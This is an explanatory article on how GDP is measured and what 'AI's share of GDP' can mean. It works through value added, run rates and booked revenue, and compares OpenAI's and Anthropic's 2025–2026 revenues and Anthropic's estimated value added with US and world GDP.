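# AI's share of GDP, and AI lab revenues compared with the US and world economies

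## What GDP counts and what "AI's share" can mean

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the standard measure of the size of an economy. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a data page of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, defines US GDP as the market value of the goods and services produced by labour and property in the United States. AI's share of GDP is the part of that output that comes from artificial intelligence, but people use the phrase for several ratios, which accounts for much of the spread between published estimates. Some divide the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which build many of the most capable AI models, by GDP. Others start from what technology companies spend on data centres, or from the output of ordinary businesses that use AI.

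GDP counts only final goods and services. A final good goes to its last user, who may be a household, a government, a foreign buyer or a company that will keep it for years as equipment. An intermediate input is something a company uses up to make another product, like the flour in a loaf of bread. The price of the loaf already includes the flour, so adding flour sales to bread sales would count the flour twice. Statisticians avoid this by summing each company's value added, which is the value of its output minus the inputs it bought from others and used up. DatasetIQ, a data site that reproduces the official note to the US growth series, gives this definition of GDP and an equivalent one, the sum of consumer spending, private investment, government spending and net exports.

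### An economy with four companies

Imagine a country with four companies and no foreign trade. A chip maker sells $100 of chips to a cloud company, which will run them in its data centre for several years. The cloud company rents computing capacity to an AI lab for $60. The lab sells $80 of access to its models to a law firm, and the law firm sells $300 of legal services to households. Nobody buys anything else.

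| Company | Sales | Inputs used up | Value added | Wages | Profit before depreciation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip maker | $100 | $0 | $100 | $40 | $60 |
| Cloud company | $60 | $0 | $60 | $10 | $50 |
| AI lab | $80 | $60 | $20 | $30 | −$10 |
| Law firm | $300 | $80 | $220 | $150 | $70 |
| Total | $540 | $140 | $400 | $230 | $170 |

GDP is $400 by all three approaches. The production approach adds up the value-added column. The spending approach adds the purchases of final users, $300 by households and $100 of investment by the cloud company. The income approach adds $230 of wages and $170 of profit. The totals have to agree because whatever a final buyer pays goes either to the seller's workers and owners or to a supplier, which divides its receipts in the same way, until all of the money has become somebody's income.

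The chips count as a final good here, even though households don't buy them, because they last longer than a year. The law firm's AI subscription is an intermediate input, so it enters GDP only through the price of legal services. If a household bought the same subscription, it would count directly as consumption. GDP therefore includes data centre spending directly as investment but has no separate entry for what businesses spend on AI services. If the chips were imported, statisticians would subtract their value and GDP would be $300.

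The lab loses $10 but still has positive value added because it pays $30 in wages. Its value added would turn negative only if it paid more for computing than it collected from customers.

In real accounts the totals agree only roughly, because agencies compile them from different records. Treasury & Risk (2026) describes the two main US gauges: GDP measures spending, and gross domestic income (GDI) measures the incomes and costs that arise in producing the same goods and services. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, reported in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% that quarter and real GDI at 4.4%. The gap was much wider a year earlier. Treasury & Risk reported GDI growth of 2.4% for the third quarter of 2025, and BEA's *Charting the Economy* (2026) later put GDP growth for that quarter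 at 4.4%. A two-point gap in annualized growth over one quarter amounts to about half a percent of GDP, or roughly $150 billion a year. An estimate of AI's share at a few tenths of a percent of GDP is therefore smaller than the uncertainty in GDP itself.

### Five quantities that people call AI's share

Every transaction in the four-company economy is known, and its "AI share" could still be 5% or 55%.

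| Numerator | Amount | Share of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lab's revenue | $80 | 20% |
| The lab's value added | $20 | 5% |
| Value added of the lab, the cloud company and the chip maker | $180 | 45% |
| Investment in AI equipment | $100 | 25% |
| Value added of the business that uses AI | $220 | 55% |

Revenue over GDP is the easiest ratio to compute, because companies announce their revenue or journalists uncover it. It compares sizes and is not strictly a share, since the lab's $80 of revenue includes $60 of computing that another company produced. Adding up the revenues of a whole supply chain makes the problem worse. The three technology companies in the example sell $240 between them, or 60% of GDP, while their value added is 45%. Total sales in the example's economy come to 135% of GDP. Sales and value added can also grow at very different rates. In the second quarter of 2026,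 real gross output, which includes intermediate sales, rose at an annual rate of 5.0%, while real GDP rose 2.2% (Financial Express, *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate*, 2026). Still, revenue is a fair measure of how much buyers are willing to pay for AI, and it is available within weeks.

Value added divided by GDP is a true share, in the sense that the shares of all industries add up to 100%. But it is hard to decide which companies belong to the AI industry. AI's share is 5% if only the lab is counted and 45% if its suppliers are included. Those suppliers have suppliers too, and it is not obvious whether a power station that sells half its electricity to a data centre should count.

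AI investment as a share of GDP measures what companies spend preparing to supply AI. The $100 of chips would count toward that year's GDP even if the cloud company never found a customer for them. A high figure therefore shows that investors expect a lot from AI, but not whether AI produces much yet. It can also overstate domestic production because it includes imported chips.

Counting the output that other businesses produce with AI gives the largest and least precise figure for AI's share. If the law firm produces $220 of value added with AI and would have produced $200 without it, AI accounts for $20. But nobody can observe the $200, so it has to be estimated from experiments or from comparisons with firms that don't use AI. Official statistics credit the whole $220 to legal services.

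The remaining quantity is AI's part in GDP growth. It needs figures for two periods, and some care about prices.

### Prices, growth rates and contributions

A nominal figure uses the prices of its own time. To get a real figure, statisticians remove price changes by dividing the nominal figure by a price index, called a deflator. Suppose spending on rented computing rises 10%, from $60 to $66, while the price of a unit of computing falls 20%. Real output has then grown 37.5%, since 1.10 divided by 0.80 is 1.375. If list prices stay the same but the chips become twice as fast, statisticians who adjust for quality treat the price as having halved, so each dollar spent counts as twice as much real output.

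The choice of deflator for technology can change the whole country's measured growth rate, whereas for most industries it matters little from one quarter to the next. BEA first estimated real growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4%, then raised it to 4.3% on 25 November. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributed the upward revision in investment mainly to software, for which the Bureau of Labor Statistics had revised its price data. Nominal growth was revised up by less, from 5.6% to 6.2%, so about 0.3 of the 0.9 points added to real growth came from lower estimated prices rather than extra spending.

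These are annual rates, which make US quarterly figures look large to readers used to other countries' statistics. BEA reports the growth over a full year if the quarter's pace continued, so a rate of 4.3% means that the economy grew by about 1.1% between the second quarter and the third. Annualizing enlarges big changes most. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026), which covered the first estimate, reported that investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, or about 8% within the quarter.

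A component's contribution to growth is the number of percentage points of GDP growth that come from it. To a close approximation it equals the component's share of GDP in the earlier period multiplied by its own real growth rate. This is how a very small sector can supply much of the growth in a year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth | Contribution to GDP growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI sector | $100 | $200 | 100% | 1 percentage point |
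| Everything else | $9,900 | $10,100 | 2.0% | 2 percentage points |
| GDP | $10,000 | $10,300 | 3.0% | 3 percentage points |

Prices are constant in this example. The AI sector starts at 1% of GDP and doubles from $100 to $200, which accounts for a third of that year's growth. "AI is 1% of the economy" and "AI accounts for a third of growth" can therefore both be right. By the second year, the sector is 1.9% of GDP. If it stays at $200 in the third year, it contributes nothing to growth, even though it is twice as large as it was at the start. A sector's contribution depends on how fast it is changing, so an investment boom that levels off stops adding to growth, even if investment remains very high.

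Contributions to growth are safer to quote in percentage points than as shares of growth, because some components subtract from the total. Financial Express reported that in the second quarter of 2026 consumer spending contributed about 2.5 points, investment 0.8 and exports 0.5, but the total was only 2.2 because imports and government spending pulled it down. Consumer spending thus supplied about 114% of growth. Investment supplied more than a third, but that share is less meaningful than it seems because the positive shares sum to more than 100%.

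Contributions to GDP growth are also only arithmetic, so they don't show what would have happened without AI. In that case, some of the same engineers, electricians and savings would have gone into other projects.

### Where AI sits in official statistics

Statistical agencies sort companies by what they mainly produce, so AI activity is spread across several categories. The industry breakdown that Financial Express took from BEA for the second quarter of 2026 has no entry for AI. It shows real estate contributing 0.57 percentage points to growth, information 0.52, durable goods manufacturing 0.50, and professional, scientific and technical services 0.28. In the four-company economy, the chip maker would fall under durable goods, the cloud company under information, and the law firm under professional services. The lab would probably also fall under information, which includes film studios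 and telephone companies.

The spending side of GDP has no separate line for AI either. Reporters usually connect the AI boom with investment in equipment, software, and research and development, and Boston 25 News gave third-quarter growth rates for all three. But information processing equipment includes office laptops, and software includes payroll programs, so anyone who wants a figure for AI has to decide how much of each line to count.

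In March 2025, the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a new edition of the System of National Accounts, the manual that statistical agencies follow. It treats AI as a type of computer software and recommends that countries show it as a separate item within software. Countries are to move to the new rules around 2029 and 2030, and BEA's quarterly figures for 2026 have no such item. The item will cover AI systems as assets that companies invest in. Chips will remain under equipment and data-centre buildings under structures, and the AI industry's value added will still have to be calculated separately. The economist Anton Korinek and his co-author McKelvey have proposed separate accounts for AI.

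### The dollar size of the US and world economies

US GDP was running at about $33.06 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026. This figure starts from the second-quarter level of $32.563 trillion in Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a copy of the official series, and applies the 6.2% annual rate of nominal growth from BEA's second estimate. The first estimate was $33.01 trillion, so the revision added about $46 billion, more than 0.1% of GDP.

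This too is an annual rate, and the country produced about a quarter of that sum between July and September. AI companies often quote a "run rate", which scales up a recent month or quarter of revenue to a full year, so it is reasonably comparable with GDP at an annual rate. The right comparison for revenue earned over a calendar year is GDP for the same year. For 2025 that is $30.86 trillion, the average of the four quarterly rates.

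Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) reports October 2026 forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) of more than $128 trillion for world GDP in 2026, including $32.64 trillion for the United States. The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives world GDP as $118.2 trillion for 2025 and forecasts $126.3 trillion for 2026. Part of the apparent increase from $118.2 trillion to $128 trillion therefore comes from the upward revision of the 2026 forecast between April and October.

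| | GDP | 0.1% | 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, third quarter of 2026, annual rate | $33.06 trillion | $33 billion | $331 billion |
| United States, 2025 | $30.86 trillion | $31 billion | $309 billion |
| World, 2026 (forecast) | $128 trillion | $128 billion | $1.28 trillion |
| World, 2025 | $118.2 trillion | $118 billion | $1.18 trillion |

The world figures convert each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. The alternative, purchasing power parity, values a haircut in Delhi and a haircut in Chicago at similar prices, which makes poorer economies look larger. It is better for comparing living standards, and on that basis the IMF puts world output in 2025 at $210.3 trillion. But AI labs receive their revenue in dollars, or in foreign money that they exchange at market rates, so GDP should be converted the same way. Revenue of $100 billion a year equals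 about 0.3% of US GDP and 0.08% of world GDP at market exchange rates, but only about 0.05% of world GDP at purchasing power parity.

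## OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues compared with US and world GDP

The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, passed $100 billion a year in the summer of 2026. By late autumn it was about $131 billion, equal to 0.4% of US GDP and 0.1% of world GDP. In 2025, the two companies' combined revenue was about $17.7 billion, less than 0.06% of US GDP. Correct figures for the labs' size relative to the US economy can therefore differ by a factor of seven, depending on whether they use the late-2026 run rate or 2025 revenue.

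### Run rates from 2023 to late 2026

Most of the early revenue figures come from journalists with sources inside the companies. In late 2023, Heeter, Efrati and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Tops $1.6 Billion as Customers Shrug Off CEO Drama* that OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen from $1.3 billion to more than $1.6 billion in about two months. The research group Epoch AI collects such reports along with the companies' own disclosures. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, Epoch's You and Bye (2026) added the two labs' annualized revenues and got $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026.

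| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2024 | over $1.6 billion | | $2.1 billion |
| Start of 2025 | $6 billion | $1 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Start of 2026 | $21.4 billion | over $9 billion | $30 billion |
| August 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion |
| Late 2026 | $50 billion | $81 billion | $131 billion |

The columns don't add up exactly because the figures come from different reports and dates. OpenAI's $6 billion is from Digital Watch's *Strong growth pushes OpenAI past $20 billion in annualised revenue*. Its $21.4 billion is from RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue*, which put the run rate at $25 billion two months later. The last row combines Anthropic's figure for 31 October 2026 with OpenAI's for the end of November.

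Combined revenue roughly tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and has more than quadrupled again in 2026. Most of the latest increase came from Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*, Anthropic's run rate was $4 billion in July 2025 and had passed $9 billion by January 2026. It more than tripled in the next three months, bringing Anthropic about level with OpenAI. Epoch AI had fitted exponential trends to earlier data and projected that Anthropic would catch up in August 2026, when each company would have a run rate of about $43 billion. Anthropic's run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

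Growth has since slowed. The combined run rate doubled from $55 billion in about four months after the end of March, then rose only 25% in roughly the next three. Anthropic's run rate grew about 9% in two months, from $65 billion at the end of July to about $71 billion at the end of September, if the July figure is right. It then grew 14% in October alone, to $81 billion. The September and October figures come from *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026), and the September one is Ehsan's own calculation.

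OpenAI's run rate did not grow in October or November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), which also reported that the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's internal projections. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* used that shortfall to estimate a year-end target of about $62 billion, and linked the weak sales largely to the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. That target is lower than the one OpenAI gave investors in October, when, according to The Paypers, it told them that its run rate had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of the year.

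The target OpenAI missed was probably one it had raised during the year. Before Anthropic overtook OpenAI, Epoch AI noted that OpenAI was reportedly budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026. OpenAI's run rate had already grown 2.3 times by November. OpenAI also cut the prices of its cheaper models in the autumn and said customers used them more as a result. If prices fell while revenue stayed flat, OpenAI's real output rose, and a comparison with nominal GDP does not capture that growth.

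### How the companies calculate a run rate

Anthropic's formula multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, then adds one month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. Usage fees depend on how much work customers give the models, while subscriptions cost the same each month. Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, almost a year. A 28-day period also includes four of each day of the week, which keeps weekends from distorting the result. Anthropic seems to have used this method since at least May, when Willison (2026) quoted the same formula from a Reuters columnist.

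Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which draws on the document Anthropic prepared for selling its shares to the public, gives enough detail for a worked example. Subscriptions brought in $789 million of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion of revenue in 2025, or about 17%. Suppose that they had the same share of the run rate in October 2026:

| | Recent revenue | Multiplier | Run rate |
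| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usage fees, 28 days | $5.16 billion | 13 | $67.1 billion |
| Subscriptions, one month | $1.16 billion | 12 | $13.9 billion |
| Total | | | $81.0 billion |

An $81 billion run rate is therefore based on about $6.3 billion of actual sales. Every extra $100 million of usage during the 28 days adds $1.3 billion to the run rate, whether or not customers maintain that usage.

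A few large customers could noticeably change Anthropic's run rate. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, reported that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers have no long-term contract. The five average about 5% each, so losing one of average size would cut the run rate by around $4 billion. Anthropic warns in its filing that the run rate is not a forecast or a substitute for revenue under standard accounting rules. It adds that no outsider has verified the figure, that holidays can make it fluctuate, and that the company expects its growth to slow, possibly sharply.

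OpenAI may calculate its run rate a little differently. Heeter and colleagues described the 2023 figure as the previous month's revenue multiplied by 12. If a company charges by usage, multiplying a 31-day month's revenue by 12 counts 372 days of sales. This overstates a year's revenue by about 2%, which is small compared with the effect of growth.

### Revenue already earned

Booked revenue is what a company records in its accounts for a period that has ended. Anthropic's was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash*. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.24 billion, as Mint reported from an amended filing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives figures for individual quarters, and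 subtraction from the longer periods supplies the missing ones:

| Quarter | Anthropic's booked revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.38 billion | |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter in dollars as well as in percentages. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, after rising by $6.8 billion in the second quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raised the possibility that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, and for its other products was nearing saturation. The October jump in the run rate is some evidence against that. The run rate grew 14% that month, which would compound to 48%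 over a quarter, about the same as the third quarter's growth.

OpenAI is private, so its booked revenue figures come from reports of what it tells shareholders. Its revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, almost exactly the $13 billion it was aiming for when Cyprus Mail (2025) reported first-half revenue of $4.3 billion. The second half therefore brought in about twice as much as the first. Gizmodo reported revenue of $5.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion for the second.

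At the end of 2025, OpenAI's run rate was more than one and a half times what it had earned over the year, and Anthropic's was about twice. This gap is simply a consequence of growth. A year's revenue reflects the average rate of sales over twelve months, including the low rates at the beginning, while a run rate reflects only the last few weeks. If the rate grows by a steady percentage from A at the start of the year to B at the end, then

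revenue for the year = (B − A) ÷ ln(B ÷ A),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For OpenAI in 2025, A was $6 billion and B was $21.4 billion. The difference is $15.4 billion and the logarithm is 1.27, which gives $12.1 billion, not far below the actual $13.07 billion. A company whose sales didn't grow would have a run rate equal to its yearly revenue, apart from seasonal swings.

The same thing happens within a quarter. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion, which corresponds to its annual rate of sales around mid-August. That falls between the run rates of $65 billion reported for the end of July and $71 billion calculated for the end of September, so Anthropic's run rate is consistent with its accounts.

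OpenAI's figures are harder to reconcile. Its revenue from April to June averaged $26.8 billion on an annual basis, but by August its run rate was supposedly above $40 billion. Sales would have had to rise by about half within a few months. That may have happened, since OpenAI told investors that growth picked up after it released its GPT-5.6 models in July. The run rate may also include some sales that the quarterly revenue does not. Until OpenAI publishes accounts, its $50 billion figure deserves less confidence than Anthropic's $81 billion.

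### Sales through cloud companies

The two labs also count some of their sales differently. Many businesses buy access to AI models through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, which bills them and keeps part of the payment. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $16, a lab that uses gross booking records revenue of $100 and an expense of $16. Under net booking, it records revenue of $84 and the same profit.

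Anthropic counts the full value of these sales as revenue. Accounting rules let a company do this when it is the "principal" in a sale, and Anthropic argues that it qualifies because it sets the prices and delivers the service itself. OpenAI counts only the share that the cloud company passes on. Reuters reported that OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars.

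The effect was smaller than that in 2025. Anthropic made $2.16 billion of sales through Amazon and Google, 47% of its revenue, and by Reuters' calculation paid them about $351 million in fees. Subtracting those fees would have reduced its revenue by 8%, from $4.59 billion to $4.23 billion. But 8% of Anthropic's $81 billion run rate is about $6 billion, so OpenAI's description may well be accurate for 2026. The correction would lower Anthropic's run rate to around $75 billion, still 50% higher than OpenAI's.

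One could also convert OpenAI's revenue to a gross figure by replacing the payments it receives from cloud companies with everything their customers pay for its models. The result would be higher than $50 billion, and much higher if the cloud companies have large sales of the models and pass on only a small share to OpenAI. A figure near $70 billion for OpenAI in late 2026 may be the end-of-year projection that OpenAI gave investors, or it may count cloud sales gross.

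For a comparison with GDP, gross revenue is the better measure of what customers spend on the models, and net revenue is closer to what the labs receive. Both give the same value added, because the cloud company's fee is an input that is subtracted from gross revenue to calculate it.

### The labs' revenue as a percentage of GDP

The table divides combined revenue by GDP for the matching period, or the nearest one.

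| | Combined revenue | US GDP | Revenue ÷ US GDP | World GDP | Revenue ÷ world GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar 2025, booked | $13.07bn + $4.59bn = $17.66bn | $30.86tn | 0.057% | $118.2tn | 0.015% |
| End of 2025, run rate | $30bn | $30.86tn | 0.097% | $118.2tn | 0.025% |
| Second quarter of 2026, booked × 4 | ($6.7bn + $11.56bn) × 4 = $73bn | $32.56tn | 0.22% | $128tn | 0.057% |
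| Late 2026, run rate | $50bn + $81bn = $131bn | $33.06tn | 0.40% | $128tn | 0.10% |

The percentages in the last row are $131 billion divided by GDP. US GDP is $33,060 billion, which gives 0.00396, or 0.40%. World GDP is $128,000 billion, which gives 0.00102, or 0.10%.

The first row is the most reliable because it compares a year's revenue with the same year's output, but it is badly out of date. The labs' run-rate revenue rose from about 0.1% of US GDP to 0.4% within 2026. Nearly all of the change came from revenue growth, because nominal GDP grew by only a few percent. The second-quarter row is a compromise, since it uses money that both companies actually earned, but from a time when their sales were much lower than in the autumn.

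The late-2026 percentages are not precise to two decimal places, because the revenue figures are for two different dates and the GDP figure is for a third. The US ratio would also fall from 0.40% to 0.38% if either Anthropic's cloud sales were booked net or OpenAI's run rate were really $45 billion. Even with these uncertainties, the US ratio is roughly 0.4%.

The ratio covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, not the whole AI market. You and Bye cite an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the generative AI industry had a run rate of about $175 billion in June 2026, after removing double counting. That was about 0.5% of US GDP and 0.14% of world GDP. Most other companies that specialize in developing models had run rates below $1 billion as of late 2025 or 2026.

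### Customers outside the United States

The 0.4% figure divides the two labs' worldwide revenue by US GDP alone. It includes, for example, what a German company pays for Claude, even though that company's output isn't in US GDP. US customers' spending on the two labs is therefore less than 0.4% of US GDP.

According to Anthropic's prospectus, US customers accounted for nearly two-thirds of its sales in 2025. If that share still held in October 2026, Anthropic's US revenue was about $54 billion a year, or 0.16% of US GDP, compared with 0.25% for its worldwide revenue. If OpenAI's US share was the same, the two companies' combined US revenue was about $87 billion a year, or 0.26% of US GDP. The assumption about OpenAI is weak, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, while ChatGPT has a large consumer audience that may be spread differently around the world.

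Foreign sales don't always have to be subtracted from the labs' revenue, however. When a US company produces a service at home and sells it to a German company, the sale is a US export and counts towards US GDP. Worldwide revenue is therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating what the labs produce in the United States, as long as they do the work there. It is the wrong measure of how much Americans spend on AI, because it includes sales to customers abroad. Comparing worldwide revenue with world GDP avoids this problem, since both cover every country.

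### Cloud computing and other comparisons

The US economy produces about $91 billion of goods and services a day. At their late-2026 run rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together would earn as much revenue in a year as the US economy produces in about a day and a half, or the world economy in roughly nine hours.

A closer comparison is AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which rents computing capacity to companies. AWS had revenue of $45.98 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Ehsan. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $16.96 billion, or 37% as much, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier. Annualized by multiplying by four, AWS's revenue is about $184 billion, or 0.56% of US GDP on the same generous basis that counts worldwide sales. The two labs' combined revenue is about 70% of that amount, though the revenues overlap because Anthropic rents computing capacity from Amazon.

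Forecasts of AI's economic impact are much larger than the labs' revenues. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* highlighted an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI's cumulative global impact will reach $22.5 trillion by 2031, which Anthropic cited as probably too low. At $131 billion a year, the two labs would need more than 170 years to take in that much. The forecast covers AI's effect on the whole economy, most of which would never appear in a lab's revenue. It also adds up several years, so dividing it by one year's GDP would make AI look far larger than it is.

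## What Anthropic and the wider AI industry add after paying for inputs

Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 equaled about 0.2% of US GDP. More than half of it went to computing, and some of the rest went to the cloud companies that resell Claude. Anthropic's value added was between 0.04% and 0.13% of GDP, depending mainly on whether training a new model counts as an expense or an investment. Neither Anthropic nor BEA publishes the company's value added, so this range is an estimate based on its accounts and some assumptions.

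### Revenue minus computing

Computing is by far Anthropic's largest cost, so subtracting it from revenue gives a first approximation of value added. The Tribune reported compute and infrastructure expenses of $9.9 billion for the third quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* provides the figures for earlier periods.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Difference |
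| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | −$1.17 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | $7.34 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.9 billion | $7.1 billion |

Multiplying $7.1 billion by four gives about $28 billion a year, or 0.09% of US GDP. The same calculation gives a negative number for the first half of 2025, because Anthropic was spending twice as much on computing as it collected from customers. Investors made up the difference.

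Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar it spent on computing in the first quarter of 2025. This rose to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.70 in the third. According to Rijo, Anthropic had rented $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, about half of its computing bill, and this costs much more than computing under its multi-year contracts. When rented computing becomes more expensive, Anthropic's value added falls and its suppliers' rises, but the total stays the same.

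Price cuts also held down the third-quarter figure, reducing nominal value added but not real output. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth from the previous quarter.

### Other purchases, pay and depreciation

Anthropic buys more than computing, so $7.1 billion overstates what was left after all its purchases. Its biggest other cost is probably the fees it pays to partners, including the cloud companies that sell Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reported that these fees rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so they were at least 17% of revenue in the first half of 2026. The fees to Amazon and Google were about 8% of revenue in 2025. If most of the partner fees were for cloud sales,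 the $75 billion estimate of Anthropic's run rate after fees is too high, and $67 billion would be closer.

Anthropic's remaining costs include both purchased inputs, such as legal work, advertising and office rent, and wages, which are part of value added. It is easier to start from profit than to separate these costs. A company's value added is its operating profit before depreciation plus what it pays its workers.

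| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Operating loss | −$0.6 billion |
| Add back donation matching | $2.0 billion |
| Add back stock-based pay | $1.1 billion |
| Adjusted operating income | $2.5 billion |
| Add back cash pay (assumed) | $0.5 billion |
| Value added, before counting research as investment | $3.0 billion |

The donation charge covers Anthropic's matching of its employees' gifts to charity. A gift isn't an input to production, so it shouldn't reduce value added. The figure for stock-based pay is the amount needed to reach the $2.5 billion of adjusted operating income that The Tribune reported. It is consistent with the $2.2 billion of stock-based pay for the whole first half in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The figure for cash pay is a guess that assumes Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees average $400,000 a year in cash. If they earn twice that, value added is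 $3.5 billion.

Stock-based pay is pay for work even though Anthropic doesn't pay it in cash, and leaving it out would lower the estimate to about $2 billion. Official income statistics may record it later than Anthropic does, since it often appears in payroll records only when employees receive their shares or exercise their options.

Adding back depreciation could raise the estimate. GDP does not subtract wear on equipment, so any depreciation included in the $9.9 billion of compute expenses should count as value added. The amount is probably small for now, because Anthropic rents most of its computing. OnlyCFO reported that Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026.

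That could change as Anthropic's new leases begin. It has agreed to pay the chip designer Broadcom about $161.2 billion in rent under five-year equipment leases, an average of $32 billion a year. National accounts treat some long leases as purchases financed with a loan. If statisticians treated the Broadcom leases this way, the rent would no longer count as an input, and Anthropic's value added could rise by several billion dollars a quarter even though the chips did the same work. A total for the whole industry depends less on who owns the equipment.

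Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments total $895.4 billion, or 2.7% of one year's US GDP. But suppliers will deliver this computing over periods of up to two decades, and a contract adds nothing to GDP until someone builds the equipment or provides the service.

### Model training as investment

National accounts count a company's own research and development as investment because, like a machine, it helps the company produce things for years. BEA has done this since 2013. Nobody buys this research, so it has no sale price, and statisticians generally value it at what it cost, including the researchers' pay and the computing they used.

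Counting a trained model as an investment adds output that doesn't appear in revenue. In the four-company economy, the lab's value added was $20. Suppose $40 of the $60 it spent on computing went into training a new model, and the researchers who trained it earned $10. The lab's output is then $80 of services plus a model valued at its $50 cost. Subtracting the $60 of computing leaves $70 of value added, and the country's GDP is $450 instead of $400.

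Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimated that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use, $2.38 billion to serving paying customers, and at most $640 million to free use of Claude. If two-thirds of the third quarter's computing spending also went to training, research and internal use, counting that share as output would add $6.5 billion and raise Anthropic's value added from $3 billion to about $9.5 billion. Including researchers' pay would add at most another $1.6 billion, the estimate for all employees' pay.

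| Method | Third quarter of 2026 | Annual rate | Share of US GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue minus all purchased inputs | $3 billion | $12 billion | 0.04% |
| Revenue minus computing only | $7.1 billion | $28 billion | 0.09% |
| Revenue minus all purchased inputs, plus research at cost | $9.5–11 billion | $38–44 billion | 0.11–0.13% |

The last row is closest to the official method. The first approximation is in the middle because its two errors partly cancel out. It leaves out purchases such as partner fees, and it treats all training compute as used up.

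There are good reasons to doubt that the highest figure is useful, though. An asset normally has to last more than a year to count as investment, and AI models go out of date quickly. OnlyCFO pointed out that models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If a lab has to keep training new models just to keep its customers, training looks more like a running cost. As an illustration, OnlyCFO moved half of Anthropic's research spending into the cost of sales. This lowered Anthropic's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of sales) for the first half of 2026 to 55.5%, compared with the 85% that Tom's Hardware had calculated.

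But what researchers learn from one model helps them build the next, so the knowledge may outlast the model. Korinek and McKelvey also treat training as investment in what they call "model capital".

Another weakness of valuing research at cost is that a failed training run counts as much as a successful one with the same budget. It is unclear how much of Anthropic's internal use of Claude is research. Some is presumably ordinary office work, but a lot is software development. Financial Express reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September. BEA's figures will depend partly on how companies describe this spending in official surveys.

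### The $23.3 billion net loss

Anthropic's net loss in the third quarter was $23.3 billion, about 40 times its operating loss. Nolan attributed most of the net loss to the rising value of Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's valuation rises, those shares are worth more. Under accounting rules, Anthropic must record the increase as a loss, although it pays out no cash.

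This doesn't affect GDP because a change in the value of a financial claim neither produces nor uses up anything. National accounts record such changes separately, as holding gains and losses. The investors' accounts can show corresponding gains. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* noted that Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly on its Anthropic shares.

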